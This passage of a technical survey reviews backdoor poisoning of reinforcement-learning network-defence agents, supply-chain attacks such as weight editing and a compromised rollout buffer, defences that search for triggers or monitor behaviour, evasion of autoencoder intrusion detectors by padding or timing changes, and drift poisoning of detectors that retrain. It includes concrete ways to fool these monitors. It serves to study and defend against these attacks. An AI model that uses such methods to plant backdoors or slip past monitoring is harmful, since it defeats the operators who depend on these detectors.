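| 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45 |
| 1.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 2.2% | −51 |
| 2% | 99% | 1.9% | 5.1% | −49 |

The paper gives two different returns for the 0.5% condition. At 1%, the success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across training runs. Poisoning 1% of 5 million steps means altering about 50,000 of them.

Q-Incept depended on the false action records, and its success rate stayed below 5% when the researchers removed only that part of the attack. By the end of training, the full version of Q-Incept was rewriting the action in about 87% of the steps it poisoned, compared with about half in most of the other tasks. The failure of SleeperNets and TrojDRL shows the effect of the limit on rewards, and they might succeed on CAGE 2 without it.

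After Q-Incept, the agents' normal returns were between −44 and −51. After the other two attacks, which planted almost no working backdoors, they were between −39 and −64. An operator comparing these agents by their normal returns could not have picked out the ones with a backdoor.

The trigger is the least realistic part of the test. It was an extra number at the end of the agent's observation, which the attacker set to 1 to activate the backdoor. CAGE 2 doesn't normally include this number, and no event on the simulated network could change it. The researchers added it so that triggered and normal observations could never be confused, which let them compare the poisoning methods fairly. The result shows that an attacker who can edit the training data can train a network defender to stop defending, but an intruder would still need a way to produce the trigger.

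A real trigger would have to be a pattern in what the sensors already report. If the pattern also occurred in normal operation, the agent would sometimes do nothing when no attacker was present, and its normal return would fall. Rathbun and colleagues expect attacks to work as long as triggered states are rare enough during normal training, but they did not test this on a network. The CAGE 2 experiment measured how often the agent did nothing but not how much damage an intruder could do in the meantime.

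### Downloaded components and policies

All of these attacks need access to the victim's training process. *Fox in the Henhouse* and Vyas's thesis called such access unrealistic, and newer attacks are designed to avoid it. Attackers could use the software supply chain, meaning the code and models that developers take from others. A company is unlikely to write its own training software, and it may prefer to buy a trained policy because training takes many practice rounds. Researchers already share trained policies, and the weights of the two reference defenders for CAGE 4 are public. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with those weights.

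*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks on this supply chain. One of them, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, a software component that stores an agent's recent experience during training and that developers rarely inspect. The malicious version detects a trigger, a white pixel in the corner of the image, and alters the stored observations and rewards so that the agent learns the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to enter the victim's systems, but must get the victim to install the component.

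Retraining the agent does not remove this backdoor if the same component is still in use, because the component poisons the new training too. Vyas and colleagues conclude, by reasoning rather than experiment, that TrojanentRL defeats every defence based on retraining. The conclusion holds only if the defender keeps the compromised component, since retraining with a clean copy would not plant the backdoor again.

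InfrectroRL attacks a policy after training by editing its weights. It needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor. The attacker turns one neuron in the first layer into a switch that responds only when part of the input closely matches the trigger. Further edits carry the signal through one neuron in each later layer until it forces the target action. On normal inputs the switch stays off, and the policy behaves like the original with those neurons removed. The tampering is therefore harder to notice the less the original policy relied on them.

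Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. InfrectroRL succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, and its agents kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance. TrojanentRL succeeded at least 96% of the time in three of the games. In the other three, it succeeded only 23% to 31% of the time, but its trigger reduced the agents' scores by 41% to 78%, so an attack with a low success rate can still do serious damage.

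The researchers also tested InfrectroRL against BIRD and SHINE, two defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. The table shows average scores after each defence:

| Game | TrojDRL after SHINE | InfrectroRL after SHINE | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfrectroRL after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
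| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

The defences restored good play in policies backdoored with TrojDRL but not in those backdoored with InfrectroRL. The SHINE results call for some caution because Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published Atari performance, even with the official code and advice from its first author.

These methods are probably not limited to games, because a network defender's policy is also a neural network and its training software also has a buffer. In an Atari game, the attacker adds the trigger to the screen as a patch of pixels, but an intruder on a network has to make the sensors report the trigger. Nobody appears to have tested either attack on a policy that defends a network.

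In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Chen and colleagues describe an attack through a different part of the supply chain. The attacker supplies another agent or part of the training environment, and plants the backdoor through legitimate interactions with the victim. This could matter for network defence because developers often train their agents against attack scripts that someone else wrote.

### Cleaning the observations

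A defender could also try to remove the trigger before it reaches the policy. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a method that collects observations from clean runs, finds their main patterns using singular value decomposition, and removes whatever does not fit those patterns from each new observation. It leaves the policy unchanged.

In Q\*bert, this reduced Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while the agent still played well. Rathbun and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker. The cleaning process left traces of the trigger in the image, so the attacker ran the same process in advance and trained the backdoor to respond to those traces. When the attacker later showed the original trigger, the defence turned it into the traces that activated the backdoor. No setting of the defence both blocked this attack and let the agent play well.

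### Searching for the trigger

Plan2Cleanse looks for triggers before deployment. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender cannot inspect the policy's weights or training data, but can run it in a simulator and observe its rewards. The search looks for the adversary's sequence of actions that lowers the agent's return most:

maximise over a₁, …, a_T: E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (−rₜ) ]

where aₜ is the adversary's action at step t and rₜ is the agent's reward. Trying every sequence is impossible. If an intruder had 100 possible moves at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sequences of ten moves. Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates some of the sequences and spends more of its effort on those that have done the most damage so far. When actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot's joints, it also samples more densely around the most damaging ones.

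During use, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the adversary's latest action is close to part of a known trigger. If it is, the defence simulates several possible responses over the next few steps and replaces the policy's action with the best one. Otherwise, the policy runs normally.

Chen and colleagues tested this on contests between simulated robots, a simulated mobile phone network and Atari games. In the humanoid robot contest, the search found triggers more than 99% of the time. In the hardest version of the phone network, its detection rate was at least 61 percentage points higher than those of the comparison methods. Replacing the policy's actions raised the humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%. The phone network is the closest of these to computer security, but its agent manages connections and transmission power and does not defend against intruders.

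In network defence, a low return can come from a backdoor or from an ordinary weakness in the policy. The hand-written attacker Wrecker greatly lowered KEEP's return without any backdoor, and a search for damaging moves could find Wrecker's tactics as easily as a planted trigger. The operator would want to know about both, but retraining or replanning might correct an ordinary weakness, while a backdoor would also be a reason to distrust the supplier.

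Plan2Cleanse also needs a good simulation of the network, the same requirement that makes defender agents hard to train. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. An adaptive attacker could choose a long sequence that does no damage until its last step, which would leave the search with little to guide it.

### Watching the agent's choices

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the policy's output instead of looking for a trigger. They argue that planting a backdoor shifts the probabilities of a policy's actions, slightly even when the trigger is absent. For each step, their method computes a drift score:

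Dₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₜ,ₖ is the probability the policy gives to action k at step t, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose a clean agent's average probabilities are 0.6 for waiting, 0.2 for isolating and 0.2 for restoring, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. If the probabilities change to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, each is three standard deviations from its mean, and the score is ½ × (9 + 9 + 9) = 13.5. If each were one standard deviation away, the score would be 1.5.

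BehaviorGuard flags a run if the average score and the share of unusual scores are together higher than in 95% of clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty triggers a false alarm. To block the backdoor during use, it starts replacing the policy's actions after five steps in a row with high scores. Half of the time, it substitutes the action that was most common at the same point in clean runs.

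With the trigger present, BehaviorGuard raised the average Breakout score from 33 to 518 (the score without an attack was 445) and the Pong score from 2 to 18. In three contests between simulated robots, it restored win rates to about their normal level. Against Q-Incept, a reward-constrained attack, it recovered all of the lost performance, while BIRD recovered 64% and SHINE 72%. The whole process took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE.

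Yu and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard on security data, and its assumptions fit network defence poorly. It needs examples of clean behaviour, which they expect to come from a few test runs or old logs. A company with a single downloaded policy can record how that policy behaves without the trigger, but has no clean version to compare it with. Even an agent without a backdoor should behave unusually during a real intrusion, so BehaviorGuard's scores might rise just when the agent's responses matter most.

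The replacement actions are another problem. The usual action at step 12 may be reasonable in a game that always starts the same way, but on a network the right action depends on where the intruder is. If most clean runs were quiet, the usual action would be to wait, which is what an attacker would want.

Yu and colleagues leave for future work the case of an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift score low. A simpler attack might also work. Under the published rule, BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five high scores in a row, so an attacker could show the trigger for four steps, remove it for one and repeat. If the score fell to normal whenever the trigger was absent, BehaviorGuard would never replace an action. A network intruder might need the trigger for even fewer steps, since a single missed response could be enough to reach the database.

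## Disguising malicious traffic from an autoencoder

The attacks in the last four sections misled the defender agent. The imagined company's agent depends on the autoencoder's alarms, so an intruder who sets off none may not need to attack the agent at all. With e for the reconstruction error and τ for the alarm threshold, as before, the intruder looks for a change δ to the traffic such that

e(x + δ) ≤ τ, and x + δ is real traffic that still carries out the attack

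The error only has to fall below τ, not to zero. The second condition makes the problem hard, because without it the intruder could send ordinary traffic that steals nothing.

### A detector with two features

Suppose a detector uses only two features of a connection: the megabytes a laptop sends to an outside server, x₁, and the megabytes it receives, x₂. In this network's benign traffic the two are about equal, and the autoencoder has learned only that. Its hidden representation is a single number, the average m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and it rebuilds the connection as (m, m). Geometrically, this is the projection of the point (x₁, x₂) on the line x₁ = x₂. The squared error is

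e = (x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² = (x₁ − x₂)² / 2

An intruder sends 4 MB of customer records to a server they own and receives nothing back. The autoencoder rebuilds (4, 0) as (2, 2), with an error of 4 + 4 = 8. The intruder then has the server send back 2 MB of junk. The autoencoder rebuilds (4, 2) as (3, 3), and the error drops to 1 + 1 = 2. If the alarm threshold τ is 4, the padded connection raises no alarm, even though all the records have left the company.

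Padding works here because the intruder controls both ends of the connection and the theft doesn't depend on x₂. Cutting x₁ from 4 to 2 would also lower the error to 2, but it would leave half the records unsent. The intruder could send the rest in a second connection with the same error, so splitting an attack can work as well as padding it.

The autoencoder rebuilds a connection that sends 400 MB and receives 400 MB with no error, although the connection is far larger than the theft. It has learned how the two features relate, and it rebuilds any connection that fits. Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that real autoencoders have a similar problem. A large enough network can learn to rebuild malicious inputs even though it trained only on benign ones. They call this over-generalisation.

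### Kitsune and the first evasions

Researchers have often used Kitsune, a detector that Mirsky and colleagues introduced in 2018, as a target or a point of comparison. Kitsune processes packets as they arrive and takes earlier packets into account. It uses several autoencoders and calculates each packet's anomaly score from their reconstruction errors.

Rosenberg and colleagues list a 2019 white-box attack on Kitsune. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019), in *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, showed how to test anomaly detectors with changes that an attacker can make to real packets. These changes, which included splitting a packet into several and altering the delay between packets, could deceive a detector without breaking the network protocols. Hashemi and Keller used the same attack a year later and assumed that the attacker has a copy of the detector and knows all its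 parameters.

Dongqi Han, Zhiliang Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Traffic-space Adversarial Attacks on Learning-based NIDSs*, assumed that the attacker knows much less. Their attack first generates target feature values with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network invents data and another tries to tell them from real data. It then alters the malicious traffic until its features come close to those values, using particle swarm optimisation, a search in which many candidates move towards the best ones found so far. In half of the test cases against Kitsune, more than 97% of the traffic evaded detection.

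Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) write in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* that imitating benign traffic does not achieve high evasion rates because it does not fully exploit the target model's weaknesses. Two of them, Dongqi Han and Zhiliang Wang, also worked on the earlier paper. This claim and the 97% figure can both be true, since the figure covers only half of the Kitsune cases and the later paper considers many kinds of detector.

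### Hiding part of the input

Hashemi and Keller proposed a defence against both over-generalisation and evasion, called RePO. During training, it hides a random 75% of each input on average, and the autoencoder has to rebuild the whole input from the rest:

Loss = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ ⊙ rᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here F is the autoencoder, N is the number of training inputs, and rᵢ is a random mask of ones and zeros. ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, so a zero in the mask hides a feature. An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic should reconstruct the hidden parts of a malicious input badly, which increases its error.

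A mask can also happen to hide the features the autoencoder needs to rebuild a benign input. The full version of the defence, RePO+, therefore makes 100 copies of each input and applies a different mask to each copy. It divides the copies into five groups, takes the lowest error in each group, and adds these five errors.

The masks make evasion harder because they often hide the changes when an attacker alters only a few features. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the detector cannot predict which masks the real one will draw. The packet-level version uses 580 numbers for each packet, 29 from that packet and 29 from each of the 19 packets before it.

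Hashemi and Keller trained this version on 11.6 million benign packets from one day of a public dataset and tested it on the next four days. RePO's largest improvements in detection over other recent anomaly detectors were 29% in normal conditions and 45% under attack. An attacker with a copy of the detector could test each change against many random masks and aim for a score well below the threshold, which would reduce the protection that randomness gives.

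### Packets as an image

Finding the packet changes described so far requires searching through possible alterations. Using a gradient would be quicker, but the software that turns packets into features usually has no gradient, and the altered features may not correspond to any real packets. *PANDA* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by representing packets as an image that the attacker can convert back into packets.

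*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes how PANDA turns packets into images. PANDA writes each packet as a row of 235 bits. The first 32 hold the inter-arrival time (the delay since the previous packet). The rest hold the sender's and receiver's network addresses, hardware addresses and port numbers, and the packet's length. Stacking 235 rows makes a 235-by-235-pixel image, in which each column holds the same bit of every packet.

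The attacker collects benign traffic from similar devices and trains a surrogate autoencoder on images of that traffic. This is a gray-box attack, because the attacker must know the detector's model type and features. PANDA then applies the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate, with a mask that limits the changes to the 32 timing columns. Addresses, ports and lengths stay the same, so the packets still reach their destination. The attacker then converts the altered image back into packets and sends them past the real detector.

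Whether the attack still works depends on how much its timing matters. A port scan, which tries many ports to find the open ones, can tolerate longer pauses. A flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server may fail if the requests arrive too slowly. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that attacks borrowed from computer vision can fail in this way or produce invalid traffic. PANDA's mask reduces both risks but doesn't remove them.

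Swain and colleagues report creating adversarial intrusions from UQ-IoT, a dataset of traffic from real devices such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. Bunzel and Siwakoti follow PANDA in choosing port scans, service detection (identifying the programs behind open ports) and ARP spoofing (posing as another machine on the local network). They write that PANDA's altered traffic reliably evades the surrogate and transfers to other detectors, but they give no evasion or transfer rates for this claim, so it is hard to compare PANDA with other attacks.

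*Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) found that adversarial samples often did not transfer from one model to another. In one test, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method always succeeded against the neural network it was designed for, but only 4.8% of the time against one of the same design trained on different data. Zhang, Han and colleagues later achieved an average success rate of 70% against several kinds of detector without querying them. They combined different types of model into a surrogate and changed the features that most affected its decisions.

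Attacks have worked well against anomaly detectors. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) found that transferred attacks evaded most of the detectors tested. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against DL-Based Intrusion Detection System* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) also used a traffic representation that converts back into packets, and increased evasion by up to 99% in tests on nine detectors.

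### The sign of the gradient step

Bunzel and Siwakoti print PANDA's attack as

x_adv = clip( x₀ + ε · sign(∇L(f(x₀), x₀)) ⊙ M )

where x₀ is the original image, f is the surrogate autoencoder, L is the reconstruction error and M is the mask. The clip function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The plus sign is correct for an attack on a classifier, but an attacker who wants to evade an autoencoder has to reduce L, so the formula should have a minus sign.

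The two-feature detector shows the difference. At (4, 0), the gradient of the error is (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) = (4, −4). If the mask allows changes only to x₂ and ε is 2, subtracting the step gives (4, 2), the padded connection, with an error of 2. Adding it gives (4, −2), a connection that receives a negative amount of data and has an error of 18.

The plus sign could be a misprint, but another result in the paper suggests otherwise. When Bunzel and Siwakoti tried different values of ε, the reconstruction error rose from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.5 and then fell. They call 0.5 the best value for evasion and use it in all their experiments. If the error was highest there, 0.5 was the worst value they tried, and the altered traffic may have looked more suspicious than the original attack. The caption could also be wrong. The answer affects how much their defence results mean, and rerunning the attack and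 checking the errors would settle it.

### Two detectors for altered timing

Bunzel and Siwakoti propose two detectors to run alongside the autoencoder. The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) measures where in the image the autoencoder makes its errors. It takes the absolute difference between each pixel and its rebuilt copy and calculates

S = (error in the 32 timing columns) / (error in all 235 columns)

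It flags a window of 235 packets if S is at least 0.16. The timing columns make up 13.6% of the image, so the threshold is slightly above the share of the errors they would have if the errors were spread evenly. For camera traffic, S averaged about 0.037 in clean windows and 0.32 in altered ones. The gap was smaller for ARP spoofing, where S averaged about 0.12 in clean windows and 0.19 in altered ones.

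The Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency detector (FPC) uses only the timing bits. A small second autoencoder learns to reconstruct the timing of clean traffic in windows of 235 packets. FPC flags a window if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.36, which Bunzel and Siwakoti set at the 99th percentile of errors on clean windows.

| | RLD | FPC |
|---|---|---|
| Altered windows caught | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) |
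| Clean windows wrongly flagged | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |
| Form of the altered traffic | Numbers in memory | Saved packet files |

RLD did much worse on one device, a Lenovo smart bulb, where it caught only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered service detection. An intruder who targeted only the bulb would therefore evade RLD about three times in four. These misses barely affect the overall detection rate because the bulb supplied so few windows. RLD missed 111 windows in total, so at those detection rates the two bulb tests cannot have contained more than about 150 altered windows.

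The camera results again leave it unclear whether the attack raised or lowered the total error. There are as many clean windows as altered ones, which suggests that each altered window was paired with its original. If so, and if the error outside the timing columns stayed the same, the increase in S from 0.037 to 0.32 means the total error rose by about 42%. For the total to fall, the error outside the timing columns would have to drop by at least 29%, although the attack doesn't change those columns directly.

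An attack with the correct sign could lower the error in the timing columns, which would reduce S and make an alarm from RLD less likely. RLD might therefore catch attacks that increase the reconstruction error, which the original autoencoder should catch anyway, and miss attacks that reduce it.

### What happens when the packets are saved

Bunzel and Siwakoti also found that the disguise lost most of its effect when they saved the altered traffic as packet files and loaded it again. The reconstruction error returned almost to that of the unaltered malicious traffic. Packet files store delays in whole microseconds, and their timestamps have to move forward.

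The size of the step probably contributed to this. Every pixel in the original image is 0 or 1, so after a step of 0.5 and the clip, each altered pixel is exactly 0.5. A real packet cannot contain half a bit, so the conversion has to turn each 0.5 into 0 or 1. The gradient also does not reflect what each bit means. If the 32 bits store a whole number of microseconds, changing the last one alters the delay by a microsecond, while changing the first one alters it by about 36 minutes.

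Both detection rates are limited evidence, because neither detector was tested on traffic that could both cross a network and evade the autoencoder. FPC was tested on the saved files, in which the attack had largely stopped working, so the original autoencoder would probably have caught many of the same windows. RLD was tested on numbers in memory that do not correspond to real packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti still consider FPC's result encouraging, because it shows that the saved files contained unusual timing.

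They also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detectors. An adaptive attacker could include RLD's score in the quantity to minimise:

minimise e(x + δ) + c · S(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much weight to give RLD. The attacker could also change other fields, such as packet length, which neither detector examines separately. Because S is a share, adding errors elsewhere in the image lowers it. If the timing columns contain 32 units of error and the other columns contain 68, S is 0.32. To bring it below 0.16, the attacker would have to raise the error in the other columns above 168 units, which would double the total and might set off the autoencoder's own alarm. Running both tests together is therefore a real obstacle, but Bunzel and Siwakoti leave adaptive attacks for future work. They also tested only one type of gradient attack on one dataset.

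Detectors of adversarial traffic have done badly against attacks they were not designed for. Meskini and colleagues found that existing detectors failed without knowledge of the target model or the attack. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, generated adversarial traffic with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Their attack lowered the detectors' AUC-ROC by 0.267 to 0.534, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

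elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, doubt that such attacks are a practical threat, especially to detectors that keep learning. PANDA's loss of effect in saved files supports their view of this particular attack. The results against Kitsune are evidence against the broader claim, because Dongqi Han and colleagues altered the traffic itself and kept it working. A detector that keeps learning also gives an intruder the chance to poison its training data.

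### The cost of a stricter threshold

An operator could instead respond to evasion by lowering τ and accepting more false alarms. Return to the detector with two features, and suppose that the difference between data sent and received in benign connections follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 MB. The table shows what different thresholds would cost each side:

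| Percentile of benign errors used for τ | τ | Junk needed to hide the 4 MB theft | False alarms per million benign connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th | 5.41 | 0.71 MB | 1,000 |
| 99th | 3.32 | 1.42 MB | 10,000 |
| 95th | 1.92 | 2.04 MB | 50,000 |
| 80th | 0.82 | 2.72 MB | 200,000 |

With the threshold τ at the 99th percentile, 2 MB of junk hides the theft. Lowering τ to the 95th percentile catches that connection, whose error is 2, but it also produces 40,000 more false alarms per million connections, and the intruder can escape again by adding another 0.05 MB. A stricter threshold helps more when the intruder can change only a few features or can change them only slightly.

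PANDA's surrogate sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on benign training data. If new benign traffic resembles the training data, 5% of benign windows raise alarms, or 50,000 in a million. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need more than 100 eight-hour shifts to check them all. If the traffic also contained 100 malicious windows and the detector flagged every one, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Hashemi and Keller compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1% for this reason.

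A separate detector for adversarial traffic can be less burdensome than a lower τ, but only if its own false-alarm rate is low. *MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, caught 98.41% of adversarial examples with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which could add 50,000 false alarms per million benign inputs. RLD raised two false alarms in 39,058 clean windows, or about 51 per million.

That figure may not apply to a company's everyday traffic. The equal counts suggest that the clean windows were the unaltered versions of attacks. If so, they are weak evidence of how often RLD would flag ordinary activity. Bunzel and Siwakoti also expect networks with more varied traffic to need new thresholds. FPC flagged only one of 1,342 clean windows, although a threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 13 if the windows resemble those used to set it. Its false-alarm rate could easily be ten times higher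 on another network.

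## Poisoning an anomaly detector that keeps retraining

An autoencoder that learned a company's traffic in January may raise many false alarms by June, because employees have started using new software and servers. Operators deal with this by retraining on recent data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites two recordings of the same water-treatment testbed from different times. The plant's behaviour had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one until its designers retrained it.

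Retraining on everything would teach the detector to accept attacks, so a sensible operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm. An intruder can evade this filter with traffic that scores just below the alarm threshold. The next retraining shifts what counts as normal towards that traffic, and the intruder can then send something slightly more unusual. After enough rounds, the real attack may raise no alarm even without a disguise. The intruder doesn't need write access to the stored training data, because the detector collects the poisoned traffic from the network.

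### A toy model of drift

A toy model shows how far this can go. Suppose a detector measures one feature and raises an alarm for any value more than T away from a centre c. Clean data average 0, so c starts at 0. At each retraining, the detector sets c to the mean of a new window of data. A fraction f of that window is poison, which the intruder places at the edge of the accepted region, c + T. If all the clean data stay in the window, the new centre is

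c′ = (1 − f) · 0 + f · (c + T) = f(c + T)

The centre stops moving when c′ = c, which gives

c = fT / (1 − f)

With f at 5%, the centre moves to 0.05T, then 0.0525T, and settles at about 0.053T. With f at 50%, it moves to 0.5T, 0.75T and 0.875T, and approaches T. The intruder can hide an attack at a distance of up to c + T, which approaches T/(1 − f). That limit is 1.05T with 5% poison and 2T with 50%.

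The drift is limited because the clean data pull the centre back at every retraining. Now suppose the detector starts from its last centre and moves a fraction η of the way towards the mean m of the new data, so that c′ = c + η(m − c). If clean data still make up 1 − f of the new data, the centre settles in the same place as before, only more slowly. If all the new data are poison, m is c + T and the centre moves by ηT at every update, without limit. With η at 0.05:

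| Updates | Centre with 5% poison | Centre with only poison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03T | T |
| 100 | 0.05T | 5T |

Clean data stop pulling the centre back when the intruder controls the only source of new data, such as a sensor, or when the centre has moved so far that the detector rejects clean data as anomalies. For example, once the centre reaches T, the detector accepts only values from 0 to 2T and raises alarms on about half of the clean data.

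*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves how far poisoning can move the centre of a detector that accepts everything within a fixed radius of the mean, for any number of features. If the detector keeps n points and the attacker supplies all the new ones, i poison points move the centre by i/n radii. If the detector never discards a point, they move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it three radii takes at least 19n poison points instead of 3n. But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

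Kloft and Laskov tested the limit on 2,950 real web requests and attacks from 20 classes. The attacks were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, partly because the researchers had matched them to common features of normal requests. By the formula, an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. In simulations of the most distant attack, 14% poison failed and 16% succeeded, so the formula was accurate. A share of 15.2% means about 180 poison requests for every 1,000 benign ones, so an attacker would have to send a large number of requests to a busy website.

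An autoencoder has no single centre and may be able to learn a new pattern without forgetting the old one, so the limit doesn't automatically apply to it. Experiments are needed to measure how easily poisoned data can change the model.

### Resilience on water-treatment data

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies detectors for industrial control systems, which run physical processes such as water treatment. Sensors send readings to a controller, which operates pumps and valves. The attacker controls one sensor and might report a low water level so that the controller keeps filling a tank until it overflows. The detector receives the same false reading as the controller, but it also monitors related readings, such as the flow into the tank, which may conflict with the false level.

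The attacker knows the detector's weights and when it retrains. Write A for the attack to hide, P for the poison and D for the existing training data. The attacker's problem is then

minimise over P: the reconstruction error on A, after training on D and P together

subject to two conditions, that neither the poison nor clean data kept out of training may raise an alarm.

One of the two proposed algorithms, interpolation, starts from a normal reading and tries a value halfway to the target. If that value raises an alarm, the algorithm tries a smaller step. Otherwise, it adds the value to the poisoned training data, retrains the detector and repeats the process from that value. Suppose a normal reading is 0.5, the target is 0.9 and the detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds 0.15. The halfway value of 0.7 would have an error of about 0.2 and raise an alarm, but a step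 half as long gives 0.6, which the detector accepts. Retraining then moves the detector's reconstruction closer to 0.6, so the next value can be higher.

The back-gradient algorithm calculates how a small change to the poison would alter the trained weights, and how that would alter the error on A. The intermediate weights from training are not stored, so the algorithm recovers them by undoing the training updates one at a time, starting from the last.

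The data came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. It covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks, with 51 sensor and actuator readings per second. Ten of the attacks falsified a sensor's readings in a way that suited the experiment. Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the normal readings to lie between 0 and 1 and set the alarm threshold at 0.2.

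Neither algorithm could hide any of the ten attacks at full size. When the researchers reduced the attacks, four went undetected at sizes between 0.35 and 0.55, each needing at most two poison sequences. One of these four attacks needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 restored detection, and neither algorithm could then hide that attack. For the other three, adding two related readings to the detector blocked the poisoning. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors strongly resist poisoning.

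### Successful poisoning of the same kind of detector

The later paper by Kravchik and colleagues, first released in December 2020, reached a different conclusion with the same two algorithms. It covered seven of the ten attacks, all of them on water-level sensors. The autoencoder monitored three or four readings at a time and rebuilt sequences of 2 to 30 time steps. The table gives the number of poison sequences needed to hide each attack:

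| SWaT attack | Interpolation, 2 steps | Interpolation, 30 steps | Back-gradient, 2 steps | Back-gradient, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| 16 | 3 | failed | 1 | failed |
| 31 | 11 | 39 | failed | failed |
| 32 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 33 | 2 | 19 | 1 | failed |
| 36 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 9 |

The threshold was 0.1 for attacks 3, 16 and 31 and 0.2 for the others. With two intermediate sequence lengths included, interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 tests and back-gradient in 20. Interpolation, the simpler algorithm, probably did better because it takes larger steps, which suited the loosely related readings in the plant. Back-gradient usually did better on artificial sine waves, where the signals depended closely on one another.

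### What changed between the two papers

Kravchik and colleagues do not discuss the earlier result, but the set-ups differ in several ways that may explain why the results differ. One is how the researchers scaled the data. The later paper's autoencoder ends in a tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. Both papers take their architecture from the same earlier work, so the 2020 autoencoder probably had this limit too.

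With normal readings scaled from 0 to 1, an autoencoder with that limit cannot rebuild a value above 1. One of the SWaT attacks reports a level of 1.814, which would leave an error of at least 0.814 however much poison the detector had learned from. Even reducing an attack to 0.25 above the normal range would leave an error of at least that size, still above the threshold of 0.2. All four attacks that pushed a reading above its normal range failed at that reduced size. The later paper scaled normal readings from −0.5 to 0.5, so the autoencoder could rebuild values above the normal range. The sine-wave results fit this explanation, because attacks at the top of the wave failed when the wave ran from −1 to 1 but reached sizes of 0.3 to 0.5 when it ran from −0.5 to 0.5.

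Scaling down the attacks doesn't fully explain why the two papers' results differ. In the 2020 paper, attacks 33 and 36 failed even at a reduced size once the detector monitored four readings. In the later paper, the detector monitored the same four readings with the same threshold, but one or two poison sequences hid each attack when the sequence length was 2. Monitoring more readings is therefore not a reliable defence.

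The attacks also differed. The 2020 paper used the recorded attacks and measured roughly how far they went outside the normal range. The recordings contain only the false readings, so Kravchik and colleagues simulated each attack by altering normal data, and measured the difference between the true and false readings. By that measure, reporting a full tank as empty is a large attack, although "empty" may be a normal reading. Poisoning probably hides such attacks more easily than it hides values absent from the detector's training data. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

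The later paper shows that poisoning is possible, but not that it would be easy at a real plant. Both papers used recorded or artificial data, so the controller never reacted to the false readings. In a working plant, poisoned readings that showed a slightly low water level might cause the controller to add water, which would change the other readings. The algorithms were also too slow to calculate the poison in real time, and the attacker often needed more poisoned data than the detector had training data.

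### Attacks already in the training data

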